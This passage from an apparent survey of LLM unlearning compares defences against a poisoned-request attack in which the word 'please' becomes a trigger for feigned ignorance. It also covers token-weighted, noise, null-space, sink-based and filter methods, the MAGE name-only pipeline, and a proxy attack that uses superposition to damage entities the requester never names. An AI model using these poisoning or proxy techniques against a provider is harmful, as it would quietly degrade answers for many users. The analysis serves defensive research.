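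SU did not score highest in every combination. Under IDK, continued fine-tuning left trigger utility higher than SU did on both models (0.731 against 0.596 on LLaMA, and 0.444 against 0.373 on Mistral). Under GD on Mistral, SU's special training term did no better (0.216) than high-loss removal (0.224), which discards a third of the request.

The share recovered also rises when a defence improves the model's answers generally. A second measure is the gap between clean utility and trigger utility, which shows how much the word "please" still lowers the score. On LLaMA this gap was 0.517 with no defence, 0.340 after high-loss removal, 0.239 after continued fine-tuning and 0.063 with SU. On Mistral the corresponding figures were 0.405, 0.327, 0.340 and 0.172. SU looks better on Mistral by this measure, although about a quarter of the narrowing there came from a fall in clean utility. After an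 honest request the gap was about 0.03 on both models, so "please" still had some effect under SU, even on LLaMA.

Nobody appears to have combined the three defences. SU followed by a short clean-up might suit Mistral, where SU suppressed the forgotten authors well but left ordinary answers weak.

### Could SU make forgotten facts leak?

SU trains a model to answer questions that appear alongside text from the forget set, so a user might be able to recover a forgotten fact by asking about it and adding an ordinary question.

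The scope loss does not reward this directly. In the joined prompt above, the training answer gives Ana Reis's birthplace and omits Carmen Montenegro, so the model lowers its loss by leaving Montenegro out of its answer. However, the scope loss never trains the model to refuse one question and answer the other. If unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge, as the relearning experiments suggest, weakening the suppression in two-question prompts could weaken it for both questions.

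Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, provide the closest evidence, from honest requests. They took a Llama-2-7B chat model trained on TOFU, applied various unlearning methods, and then put one forgotten and one retained question in the same prompt, in both orders. Their separability score is

$$\text{SEPS} = \max(\text{RIS} - \text{FIS},\ 0),$$

where RIS is the average score on the retained questions in these prompts and FIS the average score on the forgotten ones. A model that answers every retained question and no forgotten one would score 1. After a request to forget 10 per cent of TOFU, the counterparts of GD, NPO and IDK scored 0.007, 0.068 and 0.073.

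GD and NPO failed because the model gave neither answer once a forgotten question appeared, and SU's scope term addresses this fault. Plain IDK failed differently: models trained to refuse single questions tended to answer whichever question came first and refuse the next. When the forgotten question came first, which is the order SU's joined prompts use, they leaked its answer and refused the ordinary question. SU should teach such a model to answer the ordinary question, but it may not stop the model from answering the forgotten one too.

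The size of the effect on ordinary answers varies between studies. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning when forgotten and retained material overlap, also joined forgotten and retained questions from TOFU. In a model unlearned with gradient ascent, joining the questions lowered the ROUGE-L score on the retained ones only from 0.323 to 0.308, though the model already answered them poorly.

Jeung and colleagues propose training on prompts that mix questions to forget with questions to retain, in both orders, with a target for each question. Their version of IDK teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to the forgotten question and answer the retained one normally. For a request to forget 1 per cent of TOFU, this raised the separability score to 0.550, while the best of ten other methods reached 0.279. It also remained effective in prompts with up to eight questions. A version for methods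 without a fixed refusal reached only 0.176 and did badly when the forgotten question came first. Mixed-prompt training sometimes gave slightly lower utility and weaker forgetting on single questions than the best existing methods.

A small change, adding a refusal to SU's scope samples, might close the possible leak without giving up the protection against poison. Jeung and colleagues did not test poisoned requests, and Ren and colleagues scored forgetting only on questions asked alone. Testing SU's unlearned models on joined prompts, in both orders, would show whether the leak exists.

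### Has SU been tested against an attacker who knows about it?

Ren and colleagues tested SU only against SA and reported no adaptive attack, so their results show only that SU helps against a requester who expects ordinary unlearning. A proper test would use an attacker who knows about the scope term, and would vary the kind, number and position of the triggers. The published tests use one trigger word per benchmark, at a single rate.

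The position of the trigger matters because SU always trains with the signal in a separate passage before the ordinary question, whereas real users usually type "please" inside the question itself. A model could do well on every scope sample by learning to ignore everything before the last question, but that rule would not help when "please" is in the last question. LLaMA evidently learned something broader. Mistral may have partly learned this shortcut, which would explain its partial recovery, but a value of $\eta$ that was too low could produce the same result.

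SU also depends on the retain data. On TOFU, the retained questions have the same form as the forgotten ones and come from the same invented world. A provider's users ask about far more than any retain set covers, and the uneven LLaMA results under GD suggest that coverage can matter. The largest models tested have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Ren and colleagues list the restriction to fine-tuning methods as a limitation.

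Ren and colleagues published the work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but no other group appears to have replicated SU or published an attack aimed at it. Later papers have focused more on the attack than on the defence. Li, Zhang and colleagues, for example, cite SA as one reason not to let requesters supply the forget set at all. The scope loss trains the model only on answers to retained questions, so SU would probably do little against the proxy requests of Li, Zhu and colleagues unless the retain set happened to include the damaged entity.

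## What other methods limit where an unlearning update takes effect?

Scope-aware Unlearning (SU) sets its boundary with extra training prompts. Other methods set it using certain tokens of the forget set, the representations of retained text, a subset of the parameters, or a module or filter that operates while the model runs. Most were designed to preserve a model's other abilities after honest requests. Low-rank updates appear to be the only ones tested on a poisoned forget set, when Ren and colleagues ran the Stealthy Attack (SA) with LoRA. For the other methods, any prediction about the effect of a forget set full of "please" is an inference from how each method works.

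### Choosing which tokens to forget

Token-level methods multiply each term of the forget loss by a weight:

$$L_f = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Plain gradient ascent sets every $w_t$ to 1. In the answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", a good weighting would put most of the weight on the last two words and little or none on "in the genre of".

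Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, take the weight from the model's uncertainty just before each token. If $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's predictions at position $t$, the weight is

$$w_t = \frac{n\,H_t}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}.$$

Entropy is low where only one continuation is plausible, as with "of" after "in the genre", and higher where several are, as with the name of the genre. The weights sum to $n$, so the method redistributes the forgetting within an answer without reducing the total. On TOFU answers with labelled key words, entropy separated key words from the rest better than every other score compared, by at least 0.06 in AUROC. The best score based only on the model's confidence in the correct word had an AUROC of 0.66.

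Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define importance by its cost to the retain set. Let $R(\theta)$ be the retain loss, $R^\star$ its lowest possible value, $\ell_i$ the forget loss on token $i$ and $\ell_{\min}$ the lowest value that loss can take. The token's *retain conflict* is

$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta\big[R(\theta) - R^\star + \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\big].$$

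This is the smallest possible conflict between suppressing the token fully and keeping the retained text intact. It should be low for "Historical Fiction", because nothing in the retain set depends on Montenegro's genre, and high for "of". Computing it directly would take a separate training run for each token, so Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU) learns the weights during unlearning instead. A linear scorer reads the model's internal representation of each token and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Every weight starts at one half, and training alternates between the model and the scorer. Two penalties push the weights towards 0 or 1 and keep their average near a budget that the provider sets.

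ATWU also replaces $\log p$ with $p^\beta \log p$, which reaches its minimum at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$ and so stops lowering an answer's probability at that point. The table separates the effect of this saturating loss from the effect of token choice, for a request to forget 10 per cent of TOFU on a model with 1 billion parameters. A language model judged the answers. The score is the percentage reduction in the worst result across rewordings of each question about the forgotten facts, minus the percentage loss on retained facts.

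| Source of the token weights | Plain gradient ascent | Saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels for the key words | 39.5 | 86.2 |
| ATWU's learned scorer | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| ATWU's scorer, with the score also in the exponent | – | 78.1 |
| Entropy, as in Koh and colleagues | 39.4 | – |
| No token selection | – | 41.5 |

Choosing the right tokens did little without a suitable loss. Plain gradient ascent on tokens selected by reference labels scored slightly below the saturating loss applied to every token. On larger models, ATWU scored 91.7 on TOFU, against 88.3 for the next best method, which produced badly repetitive text. On RWKU, it scored 58.7 against 51.9. Each figure comes from a single run. The gains were smaller on small forget sets, which give the scorer little to learn from. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), a study of the gradients that different objectives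 produce, likewise found that weighting some parts of the data helps, though every objective it examined still damaged retained performance.

Both groups tested unpoisoned forget sets. SA would probably work even against a perfect choice of tokens, because the weights control which words become less likely, not which words act as cues. On TOFU, a perfect selector would still make "Historical Fiction" less likely after a question that ends in "please". Suppressing two words per answer instead of ten might still weaken the link between "please" and acting ignorant, unless the method scales up the remaining weights to compensate, as the entropy method does.

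In running text, the forget loss also covers the inserted words, so a malicious requester can target the scores. Entropy at each position depends on the preceding words, which the requester wrote. Retain conflict is specifically weak against SA, which makes words frequent in the forget set but rare in the retain set. Suppressing such words does little harm to performance on the retain set, so by definition they count as something to forget.

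Yüce and colleagues prove that the best solution to their training problem selects only forget-specific tokens, if these separate cleanly from other tokens and the budget is not too large. The proof gives no protection here, because it counts any token as forget-specific if the model can suppress it without harming performance on the retain set. Including plenty of everyday language in the retain set would remove much of this weakness, because suppressing common words would then harm that performance.

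### Adding noise to retained representations

Random noise augmentation (RNA), the defence of Dang and colleagues, follows from their account of forgetting as an accidental backdoor. If a word from the forget set disturbs the representation of an ordinary question, a model that tolerates small disturbances should still answer. RNA changes only the retain loss. The original model processes a retained passage, RNA adds Gaussian noise $\delta$ to the representation at one layer, and the model in training has to match the noisy result. With representation misdirection (RMU), the retain term becomes

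$$\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z^r_\theta - (z^r_{\text{ref}} + \delta)\big\rVert^2, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I).$$

For NPO and related methods, the noise passes through the remaining layers and changes the output probabilities that the model has to match. RNA needs no extra pass through the model.

Dang and colleagues tested it on Zephyr-7B with the same altered MMLU questions as before, on which the original model scored 59.8 per cent. They measured hazardous knowledge by accuracy on biology and computer-security questions, which was 54.4 per cent before unlearning.

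| Unlearning method | Altered MMLU | Altered MMLU, with RNA | Hazardous knowledge | Hazardous knowledge, with RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| RMU, adaptive variant | 43.3 | 56.6 | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| NPO, with a KL retain loss | 29.4 | 48.0 | 27.2 | 27.7 |
| NPO, with a squared-error retain loss | 43.2 | 46.3 | 26.2 | 28.8 |

Across the nine unlearning methods tested, RNA recovered on average 66 per cent of the lost accuracy for methods that act on representations and 52 per cent for NPO and its relatives. Accuracy on unaltered MMLU hardly changed. Adding more noise helped up to a point, then made results worse.

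The theory behind RNA is weaker than these results. Dang and colleagues estimate the probability that the model rejects the disturbance as

$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert g^{\text{per}}\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance, and $g^{\text{per}}$ and $g$ are the gradients of the loss with and without the inserted word. They write that rejection happens with high probability, but this expression can never exceed one half. With equal variances and equal gradients it is 0.35.

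In RMU, the noise averages to zero, so it adds only a constant to the expected squared-error loss and leaves the average gradient unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come from the randomness of individual training steps, which the theorem does not model. Noisy steps may make the unlearning slightly weaker, which would create weaker triggers. Consistent with this, hazardous knowledge rose under all nine methods when RNA was added, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. A control using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a layer in training, also supports this explanation. It raised accuracy on the altered questions to 58.7 per cent under one version of NPO, but that model kept nearly all its hazardous knowledge, at 51.9 per cent. However, the rises under RNA are small compared with the accuracy it recovered, so weaker unlearning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

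All these tests used unpoisoned forget sets. Against "please", RNA has the advantage that, as with SU, the provider need not know the trigger. But RNA spreads its noise evenly over every direction of the representation, about 4,000 in a model this size, so only a tiny part falls along the direction in which "please" shifts a prompt. SA trains the model on that same shift in about 130 entries. RNA would probably recover less than SU because it trains against a random sample of all possible shifts rather than the shift itself. Models with RNA also relearned the forgotten knowledge faster than those without it, which would make any later clean-up riskier.

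### Confining the update to some parameters

An update that can change only part of the model may do less harm. *FIT to Forget* applies this idea to long streams of requests. Under plain gradient ascent, an 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on both forgotten and retained material within about 25 successive requests. For each new request, FIT masks one layer at a time, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and ranks the layers by that change. It then updates only the top $K$ per cent, so with $K = 25$ it would update eight layers of a 32-layer model. It also measures how strongly the request's text influences the loss, and handles the most influential requests with a gentler unlearning method.

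The method kept models usable through up to 300 requests. It beat two earlier methods for sequential requests by up to 0.09 on forgetting and 0.08 on retained ability, using combined measures that run from 0 to 1. None of the tests used requests with altered wording.

Limiting the update to certain layers probably offers little protection against SA, because the ranking depends on the requester's text and linking one word to ignorance should not take many parameters. The only direct evidence comes from the LoRA experiments of Ren and colleagues, in which trigger utility still fell sharply under GD, NPO and IDK.

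A finer limit restricts the direction of the update instead of its location. A linear layer turns a representation $h$ into $Wh$. Suppose the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the representations of the retain set at that layer. The provider replaces the update $\Delta W$ with

$$\Delta W' = \Delta W\,(I - UU^\top).$$

For any retained $h$, $UU^\top h = h$, so $\Delta W' h = 0$ and the layer's output does not change. This method is called null-space projection. Real retain sets vary in nearly every direction, and protecting all of them would prevent forgetting. In practice, the provider therefore protects only the main directions and accepts some error elsewhere.

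Adding "please" to a question shifts $h$ to $h + d$, and the projected update can still act on any part of $d$ that lies outside the protected directions. If "please" is rare in the retain set, most of $d$ probably lies outside them, and the projection would not block SA. In principle, a simple fix is for the provider to add sentences containing thousands of common words when it computes $U$. A protected direction stays protected however often the requester repeats the word, whereas a retain loss is traded off against the forget loss at each step. No published test of this idea is known, and the protection is exact only for a single linear layer whose inputs do not change.

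Gradient filtering applies a similar restriction to each training step. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, describe an earlier method that filters forget gradients using information from the retain gradients. In its simplest form, such a filter removes the part of the forget gradient $g_F$ that lies along the retain gradient $g_{\text{ret}}$:

$$g_F' = g_F - \frac{\langle g_F, g_{\text{ret}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{ret}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ret}}$$

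This removes the first-order damage to the retain set, but few retained prompts contain "please", so it would probably miss SA, as would a screen based on gradient overlap.

### Switching off part of the model

All these methods still train on the requester's text. A model built so that each source of training data has its own removable part needs no such training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, call their design NULLs. Within each fully connected layer, some neurons form a backbone that is active for every document. The others form a pool of *sinks*, and each source activates only a small fixed selection of them, which a random-number generator picks from the source's identifier. If $a$ is the vector of neuron activations and $m(s)$ a list of ones and zeros for source $s$, the layer passes on

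$$m(s) \odot a,$$

the element-by-element product.

Training separates knowledge into the sinks without anyone having to label what belongs there. Whenever a source appears, training pushes the backbone towards that source's facts, but updates from every other source then push the same neurons in other directions. The source's sinks meet far less interference, so they learn the facts sooner. Little error then remains to train the backbone on those facts, and it keeps mainly what many sources have in common. To unlearn a source, the provider stops using that source's selection of sinks, which requires no gradient updates.

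Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. To simulate removing an article, they replaced its active sinks with those of the most similar other article. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the average plausible wrong one. Removal eliminated most facts that appeared only in that article and left almost unchanged those that appeared in several, which closely matched a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent degraded both kinds of fact at about the same rate. In a second experiment, on the Harry Potter books, removal withstood a relearning attack that reversed ordinary gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

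This work also involved only honest removals, but its design probably resists SA better than any method that trains on the forget set. The request identifies a source and contributes no text, so there is no forget loss to turn "please" into a signal. However, the provider has to build the model this way from the start and decide then what counts as a source. The design cannot be added to a model already in service, and a person whose details are scattered over a thousand web pages would need all thousand removed.

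Permanent removal may also deplete the pool of sinks that articles share. The experiments only redirected the model to other sinks, which leaves the knowledge in the parameters. Ghosal and colleagues note that a provider could instead set the source's sinks to zero permanently. Each removal would erase 1.25 per cent of the pool, so about half would be gone after 55 removals if the selections are independent. Many valid requests together might then damage the model in a way that one poisoned request could not.

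### Filtering prompts

A provider can also leave the model as it is and place a classifier in front of it. If $c(x)$ is the classifier's estimate that prompt $x$ concerns something forgotten and $\tau$ a threshold, users receive

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases}\text{refusal} & \text{if } c(x) \ge \tau\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the unmodified model. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) works along these lines, except that it corrupts the numerical form of a flagged prompt so that the model can no longer answer it properly. Its threat model includes users who try to get past the guard. One of its stated aims is speed, since the harm from leaked private data can grow with each hour of delay and a filter takes effect without retraining the model.

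*ICCU* (2026) compares three filters on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter model. Its own method puts refusal rules into the model's context. The table gives the percentage of questions refused.

| Filter | Forgotten, 1% request | Retained, 1% request | Forgotten, 10% request | Retained, 10% request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail filter | 67.5 | 17.9 | 50.7 | 14.8 |
| Guardrail classifier | 100 | 9.7 | 100 | 0.0 |
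| ICCU | 97.5 | 7.5 | 92.5 | 0.6 |

With the larger request, the classifier made no errors. The smaller request covers 40 questions out of 4,000, and if the 9.7 per cent rate of wrongful refusals holds for all the others, the classifier would wrongly refuse about 380 questions to block 40. ICCU's refusal rates stayed about the same when users reframed their questions to get around the rules.

None of these tests involved a poisoned request, and a filter that learns from the forget set could share the weakness that SA exploits. Suppose the provider trains a classifier to tell submitted questions from an equal number of retained ones, and "please" appears in 33 per cent of the former and 1 per cent of the latter. Based on that word alone, a question containing "please" would have a 97 per cent chance of belonging to the forget set. A real classifier could also use the authors' names and might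 rely on those instead, but this isn't guaranteed. The damage would be easier to undo than in a fine-tuned model, because the model itself would be intact and the provider could inspect the refused prompts, retrain the filter or switch it off. A filter built from a name the requester gives, similar to the proposal by Li, Zhang and colleagues, would not use the requester's wording.

However, a filter does not remove knowledge from the model. Anyone who obtains the parameters can run the model without the filter, so the approach does not suit open models and may not satisfy a law that requires deletion. Some designs combine a filter with added parameters. *FIT to Forget* criticises one that pairs LoRA adapters with a detector of relevant prompts, because a detector error undoes the forgetting and the unchanged base model still contains the knowledge.

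### When the boundary is too narrow

Each of these methods can set the boundary too wide, so that ordinary questions fall inside it, which is the error SA exploits. They can also set it too narrow, so that the model still answers questions about the target when they are worded differently from the forget set.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) shows both errors after honest unlearning. It trained models to forget material involving the word "Challenger", then asked ten harmless questions that used the word in another sense. The model unlearned with RMU produced gibberish for all ten when the word was capitalised. Gradient difference gave badly degraded answers with or without the capital. JensUn, which trains the model to reply "No idea", inserted stray repetitions of "No" into six answers when the question capitalised the word and two when it did not. The model unlearned with PDU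 answered every question fluently but retained much of the target knowledge.

Token selection offers a clearer example of the narrow error. One method that Yüce and colleagues tested applies the forget loss only to nouns. It did almost as well as ATWU (0.712 against 0.717) on a measure of whether the model could still reproduce the original answers. But when a judge assessed the meaning of replies to reworded questions, the noun-only method had removed 41 per cent of the material it was meant to remove, and ATWU 84 per cent. A provider that tested only the original wording would have thought the two methods about equally good.

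*Nullify* (2026) steers a model's activations using null-space directions, without training, but its boundary is uneven. The table gives the share of replies that contained the forgotten answer.

| Form of the question | Original model | Retrained without the data | Nullify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.975 | 0.085 | 0.253 |
| Paraphrased question | 0.478 | 0.128 | 0.218 |
| Fill in the blank | 0.358 | 0.153 | 0.060 |

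Nullify removed 74 per cent of the leakage on plain questions but only 54 per cent on paraphrases. It leaked less than the retrained model on fill-in-the-blank prompts, so it suppressed more there than removing the data would have. Across six kinds of deliberate extraction attempt, its average leakage was 0.095, the same as after retraining, but results for individual kinds differed widely. When the attacker supplied the opening words of a reply, leakage was 0.222, compared with 0.087 for the retrained model.

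An attacker needs no expertise to find these gaps. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) assumes a deliberately weak adversary, who asks plain questions in various formats without optimised prompts, and still finds that unlearning methods struggle to keep the knowledge hidden. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which rephrasing or translating a question was enough to recover forgotten information. Some methods do better, such as *BLADE* (2026), which makes low-rank changes. It had the best combined score on paraphrased and altered TOFU questions on a 1-billion-parameter model, but its performance degraded when an attacker could fine-tune the model on the original forget set.

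Damage from a boundary that is too wide is harder to find, because nobody knows in advance which harmless questions to ask. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated such questions automatically in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* and found that unlearned models had lost harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks did not cover.

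## Is a request safe if its data are genuine?

Most of the defences so far still train on text that the requester wrote. A provider can avoid this by using the request only to identify what to remove, and taking the training examples from its own records or from what the model can reproduce. The Stealthy Attack (SA) then cannot put extra copies of "please" into the forget set. But the requester still decides what the provider removes, and removing some entirely genuine material does damage elsewhere.

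### Training on the provider's own copy

Huang and colleagues found that similarity checks could not separate altered images from honest copies, and they suggest retrieving the original instead. The provider searches its stored training images for the closest match to each submitted image and unlearns that match. A JPEG copy and a maliciously altered version of the same photograph then lead to the same update, so the provider doesn't need a threshold to tell them apart.

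If the provider retrieved the closest match from the original corpus, a question about Carmen Montenegro's genre that ends in "please" would lead back to the same question without "please". Retrieval should therefore stop SA's insertions, although nobody appears to have tested it on a language model. Like the membership checks, it requires the original corpus. The closest match may also belong to another person, and the provider would then remove the wrong record. Retrieval also keeps any word that is common in the original documents. A requester could publish pages full of a chosen word before the provider trains the model and later ask for those pages to be removed, though this is ordinary data poisoning followed by an unlearning request.

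### How MAGE builds a forget set from a name

MAGE (memory-graph guided erasure), a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues, accepts no data from the requester. It needs only the name of the person or thing to forget, plus a short description if the name is ambiguous. It does not need the training corpus either, because it draws the material for unlearning from the model itself.

The provider first asks the model for five to ten short statements about the target, and repeats the request ten times. It extracts the people, works, places and dates from each answer and scores every item $v$ by how often it comes up:

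$$s(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big[v \in \text{Entities}(y_i)\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th answer and $N$ is 10. If six of the ten answers about Taylor Swift mention "Blank Space", that song scores 0.6. On RWKU, MAGE keeps items that score at least 0.2, so it drops anything the model mentions in only one answer. On TOFU, the threshold is 0.3.

The provider then asks how each surviving item relates to the target, extracts new items from those answers, and filters them in the same way. This goes on for two rounds on RWKU and three on TOFU. The result is a graph with the target at its centre. The link from item $u$ to item $v$ has the weight

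$$w(u,v) = \frac{c(u,v)}{\sum_{v'} c(u,v')},$$

where $c(u,v)$ counts how often $v$ came up when the provider asked about $u$.

Next, MAGE takes random walks through the graph, starting from the target. It picks each step with probability

$$p(v\mid u) \propto w(u,v)\left(\frac{1}{1+\text{vis}(v)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\text{vis}(v)$ is the number of earlier visits to $v$. With $\alpha = 1$, the value used in the experiments, one earlier visit halves an item's chance relative to the others. The walks therefore favour what the model remembers best, but they do not keep returning to the same few facts. MAGE discards walks whose average link weight is below 0.3.

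For each pair of neighbouring items on a walk, the model writes one sentence that links them to the target, then turns it into a question whose answer is the target. One such question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, and the forget loss covers only the answer, "Taylor Swift". To protect nearby knowledge, MAGE also takes walks that start from the target's strongest neighbours and never pass through the target. These produce a *neighbour set* of questions with other answers, such as Ed Sheeran. The provider can use both sets with GD, NPO or another standard method.

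Two earlier methods also avoid using submitted text. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), the model generates subject–relation–object triplets and explanatory sentences about a concept from its own knowledge, then unlearns them. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) uses a language model to write a textbook-style forget set for a whole subject area.

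### What MAGE removes, and what else it damages

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested MAGE on a Llama-2-7B chat model with eight celebrities from RWKU. In the table, the neighbour score covers closely related facts that the model should keep, and TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz. Only GD and the version with a KL penalty used the neighbour set.

| Unlearning method with MAGE | Forgotten celebrity | Neighbouring facts | TriviaQA |
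|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.537 | 0.638 | 0.296 |
| NPO | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 |
| GD | 0.486 | 0.584 | 0.247 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.541 | 0.616 | 0.329 |

The model forgot the most under NPO, but its neighbour score fell from 0.690 to 0.404, almost as large a drop as for the celebrities themselves. This may be partly because NPO ran without the neighbour set and at about six times the learning rate of gradient ascent. Self-generated data are not the sole cause, since the neighbour score also fell under NPO, to 0.453, with a forget set that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia pages for *Opt-Out* (2024), an earlier study of removing whole entities. The model forgot slightly less with that set than with MAGE.

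The neighbour set made little difference. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with general Wikipedia text, the neighbour score fell only from 0.584 to 0.564 under GD and from 0.616 to 0.603 with the KL penalty. The neighbour set did not protect general knowledge either, since scores on the TriviaQA quiz were lower under GD than under plain gradient ascent. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe overall utility as preserved, which is consistent with the small fall on the multiple-choice test MMLU (from 0.424 to 0.412 under NPO) but not with the TriviaQA results.

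On TOFU, with two invented authors to forget, MAGE worked much less well than the benchmark's own forget set. With MAGE, the ROUGE-L score on those authors fell from 0.949 to 0.249 under NPO and to 0.450 under gradient ascent, compared with 0.034 and 0.071 using TOFU's original questions. For one author, MAGE recovered the birthplace, birth year, genre, prize and several books, sometimes alongside false alternatives, but missed his gender and his parents' jobs. A person who asked for removal by name alone could not be sure that MAGE had recovered every private detail the provider should remove.

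False statements in the forget set hardly changed the results of gradient ascent. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 mark each generated question as factually correct or incorrect, then varying the share of correct ones from none to all. *Confess What You Know*, however, found that true facts the model had never learned made an honest request more harmful. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how likely a statement is under the model, because MAGE's errors come from the model's own answers. But if entirely false questions work as well as true ones, the update probably suppresses the target's name in general more than any particular fact about it.

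The method takes less work than collecting data by hand. At ten queries a round, it took about 88 rounds per celebrity on RWKU (at most about 880 queries) and 14 rounds per author on TOFU (at most about 140).

Li, Zhang and colleagues propose MAGE partly to protect against abuse, but they did not test it against any malicious request. The "adversarial" prompts in their RWKU results are meant to extract forgotten knowledge after unlearning. MAGE's design gives some assurance against SA, because the requester no longer controls how often a word appears in the forget set. Common words in the generated questions could still become unlearning signals by accident, but the neighbour questions, which share the same style, should offset this when the provider uses them.

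The description is a weaker point because MAGE's prompts insert the requester's wording directly into the model's instructions. A long description might therefore steer what the model writes. A provider could avoid this by having requesters pick an entry from a catalogue.

### Choosing harmful examples from genuine ones

Retrieval and MAGE both ensure that the provider trains on material it can trust, but neither controls which material the requester picks. To measure how much this choice matters under retrieval, Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random forget sets of each size from the genuine CIFAR-10 training images and unlearned each one with gradient ascent. With ten images, the worst set produced 30.9 per cent error on the retained images, compared with 3.8 per cent for a normal set.

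This is much less than the damage from altered images, which cut accuracy by more than 90 points. The search was crude, so someone who optimised the choice might do more harm, but few requesters own enough training images to choose from the entire dataset. Small requests gave unstable results even without an attacker. Across honest requests for ten images, accuracy on the retained images averaged 97.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The choice of images made less difference under gradient ascent when the forget set was larger.

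Most of the harm seems to come from the approximate update and little from the loss of the data. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with exact retraining and 500 random sets of each size, the risk grew slightly with the size of the set, because retraining on less data gives a somewhat worse model. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) searched CIFAR-10 for the genuine forget sets that are hardest to unlearn, from 1 to 20 per cent of the data. Exact retraining without these sets gave models that were as accurate as those retrained without a random set of the same size, and sometimes more accurate. Because the search was for sets that are hard to unlearn, the result does not rule out a genuine set whose removal would harm a retrained model.

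Attacks that only select genuine data also work on language models, according to *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*. One version of its attack selects unaltered training examples whose removal should push the model towards wrong answers on 20 chosen questions. The tests covered three reasoning models and two ordinary language models, with up to 8 billion parameters. For the reasoning models, the attack counted as successful only if the answer was wrong and a second model judged the written reasoning to be coherent with it. Altering the text generally worked better, so restricting requesters to genuine data does reduce the harm.

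The strongest form of the selection requires full access to the model and its training data. An attacker without that access works on a substitute model and submits examples from their own similar dataset. Because those examples are not the provider's training data, retrieval would replace them with the nearest originals, which may not have the same effect.

### The proxy attack

With MAGE, a requester can only name an entity, so they cannot select individual examples. Li, Zhu and colleagues show that names alone can be enough for an attack. In their proxy attack, the requester damages a sensitive entity they never name by asking for the removal of permitted ones.

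The attack relies on *superposition*. A neural network represents far more things than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions. Even barely related entities can share directions, in which case an update that changes the representation of one also shifts the other. The requester finds permitted entities that overlap strongly with the target and requests their removal. If the provider checks whether the named entities were removed, the check will pass.

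Li, Zhu and colleagues took up to 100,000 permitted entities from Wikidata, a public database. The sensitive targets came from three datasets covering general facts, medical terms and demographic groups. They used gradient ascent and NPO to unlearn the requested entities from an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another model graded the answers to three questions about each entity from 0 to 1. The table gives the average fall in that score over the three domains and two methods, for the proxy request and for a request with the same number of randomly chosen entities.

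| Model | Proxy request: fall for targets | Proxy request: fall for unrelated entities | Random request: fall for targets | Random request: fall for unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.420 | 0.097 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Qwen | 0.242 | 0.068 | 0.062 | 0.050 |

The targets' scores fell at least as much as those of the entities the provider had meant to remove, which dropped by 0.408 on LLaMA and 0.165 on Qwen. Some damaged answers were obviously broken. When asked what Nintendo is, one attacked model kept repeating the word "known". Other answers were fluent but wrong, such as one that described death as a 2008 video game.

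The random requests are an imperfect control because Li, Zhu and colleagues matched the number of entities but not how thoroughly the model forgot them. On LLaMA, the proxy request did about twenty times as much damage to unrelated entities as the random one, so its update was probably stronger overall. A stronger update cannot explain the whole effect, because the targets still lost over four times as much as the unrelated entities. The unlearning runs also appear to have used no retain loss, since the unrelated entities set aside for training were used only in the later repair. A retain loss might reduce the damage if the retain set covered the target.

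A weaker update doesn't solve the problem, because the provider can reduce the damage to the target only by removing less of what the requester named. On LLaMA, with demographic groups as the targets, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the target score by 0.066 and the score of the requested entities by 0.033. Eight passes lowered them by 0.855 and 0.800.

The attacker can measure overlap on a different model from the same family. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as a stand-in, scores for the targets on the 7-billion-parameter model fell by 0.090 to 0.168, depending on domain and method. With a 14-billion-parameter stand-in they fell by 0.148 to 0.288, and with direct access by 0.145 to 0.358. Li, Zhu and colleagues do not report transfer between families, so a provider whose model has no publicly available relatives may be harder to attack.

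### How SAUP finds the entities at risk

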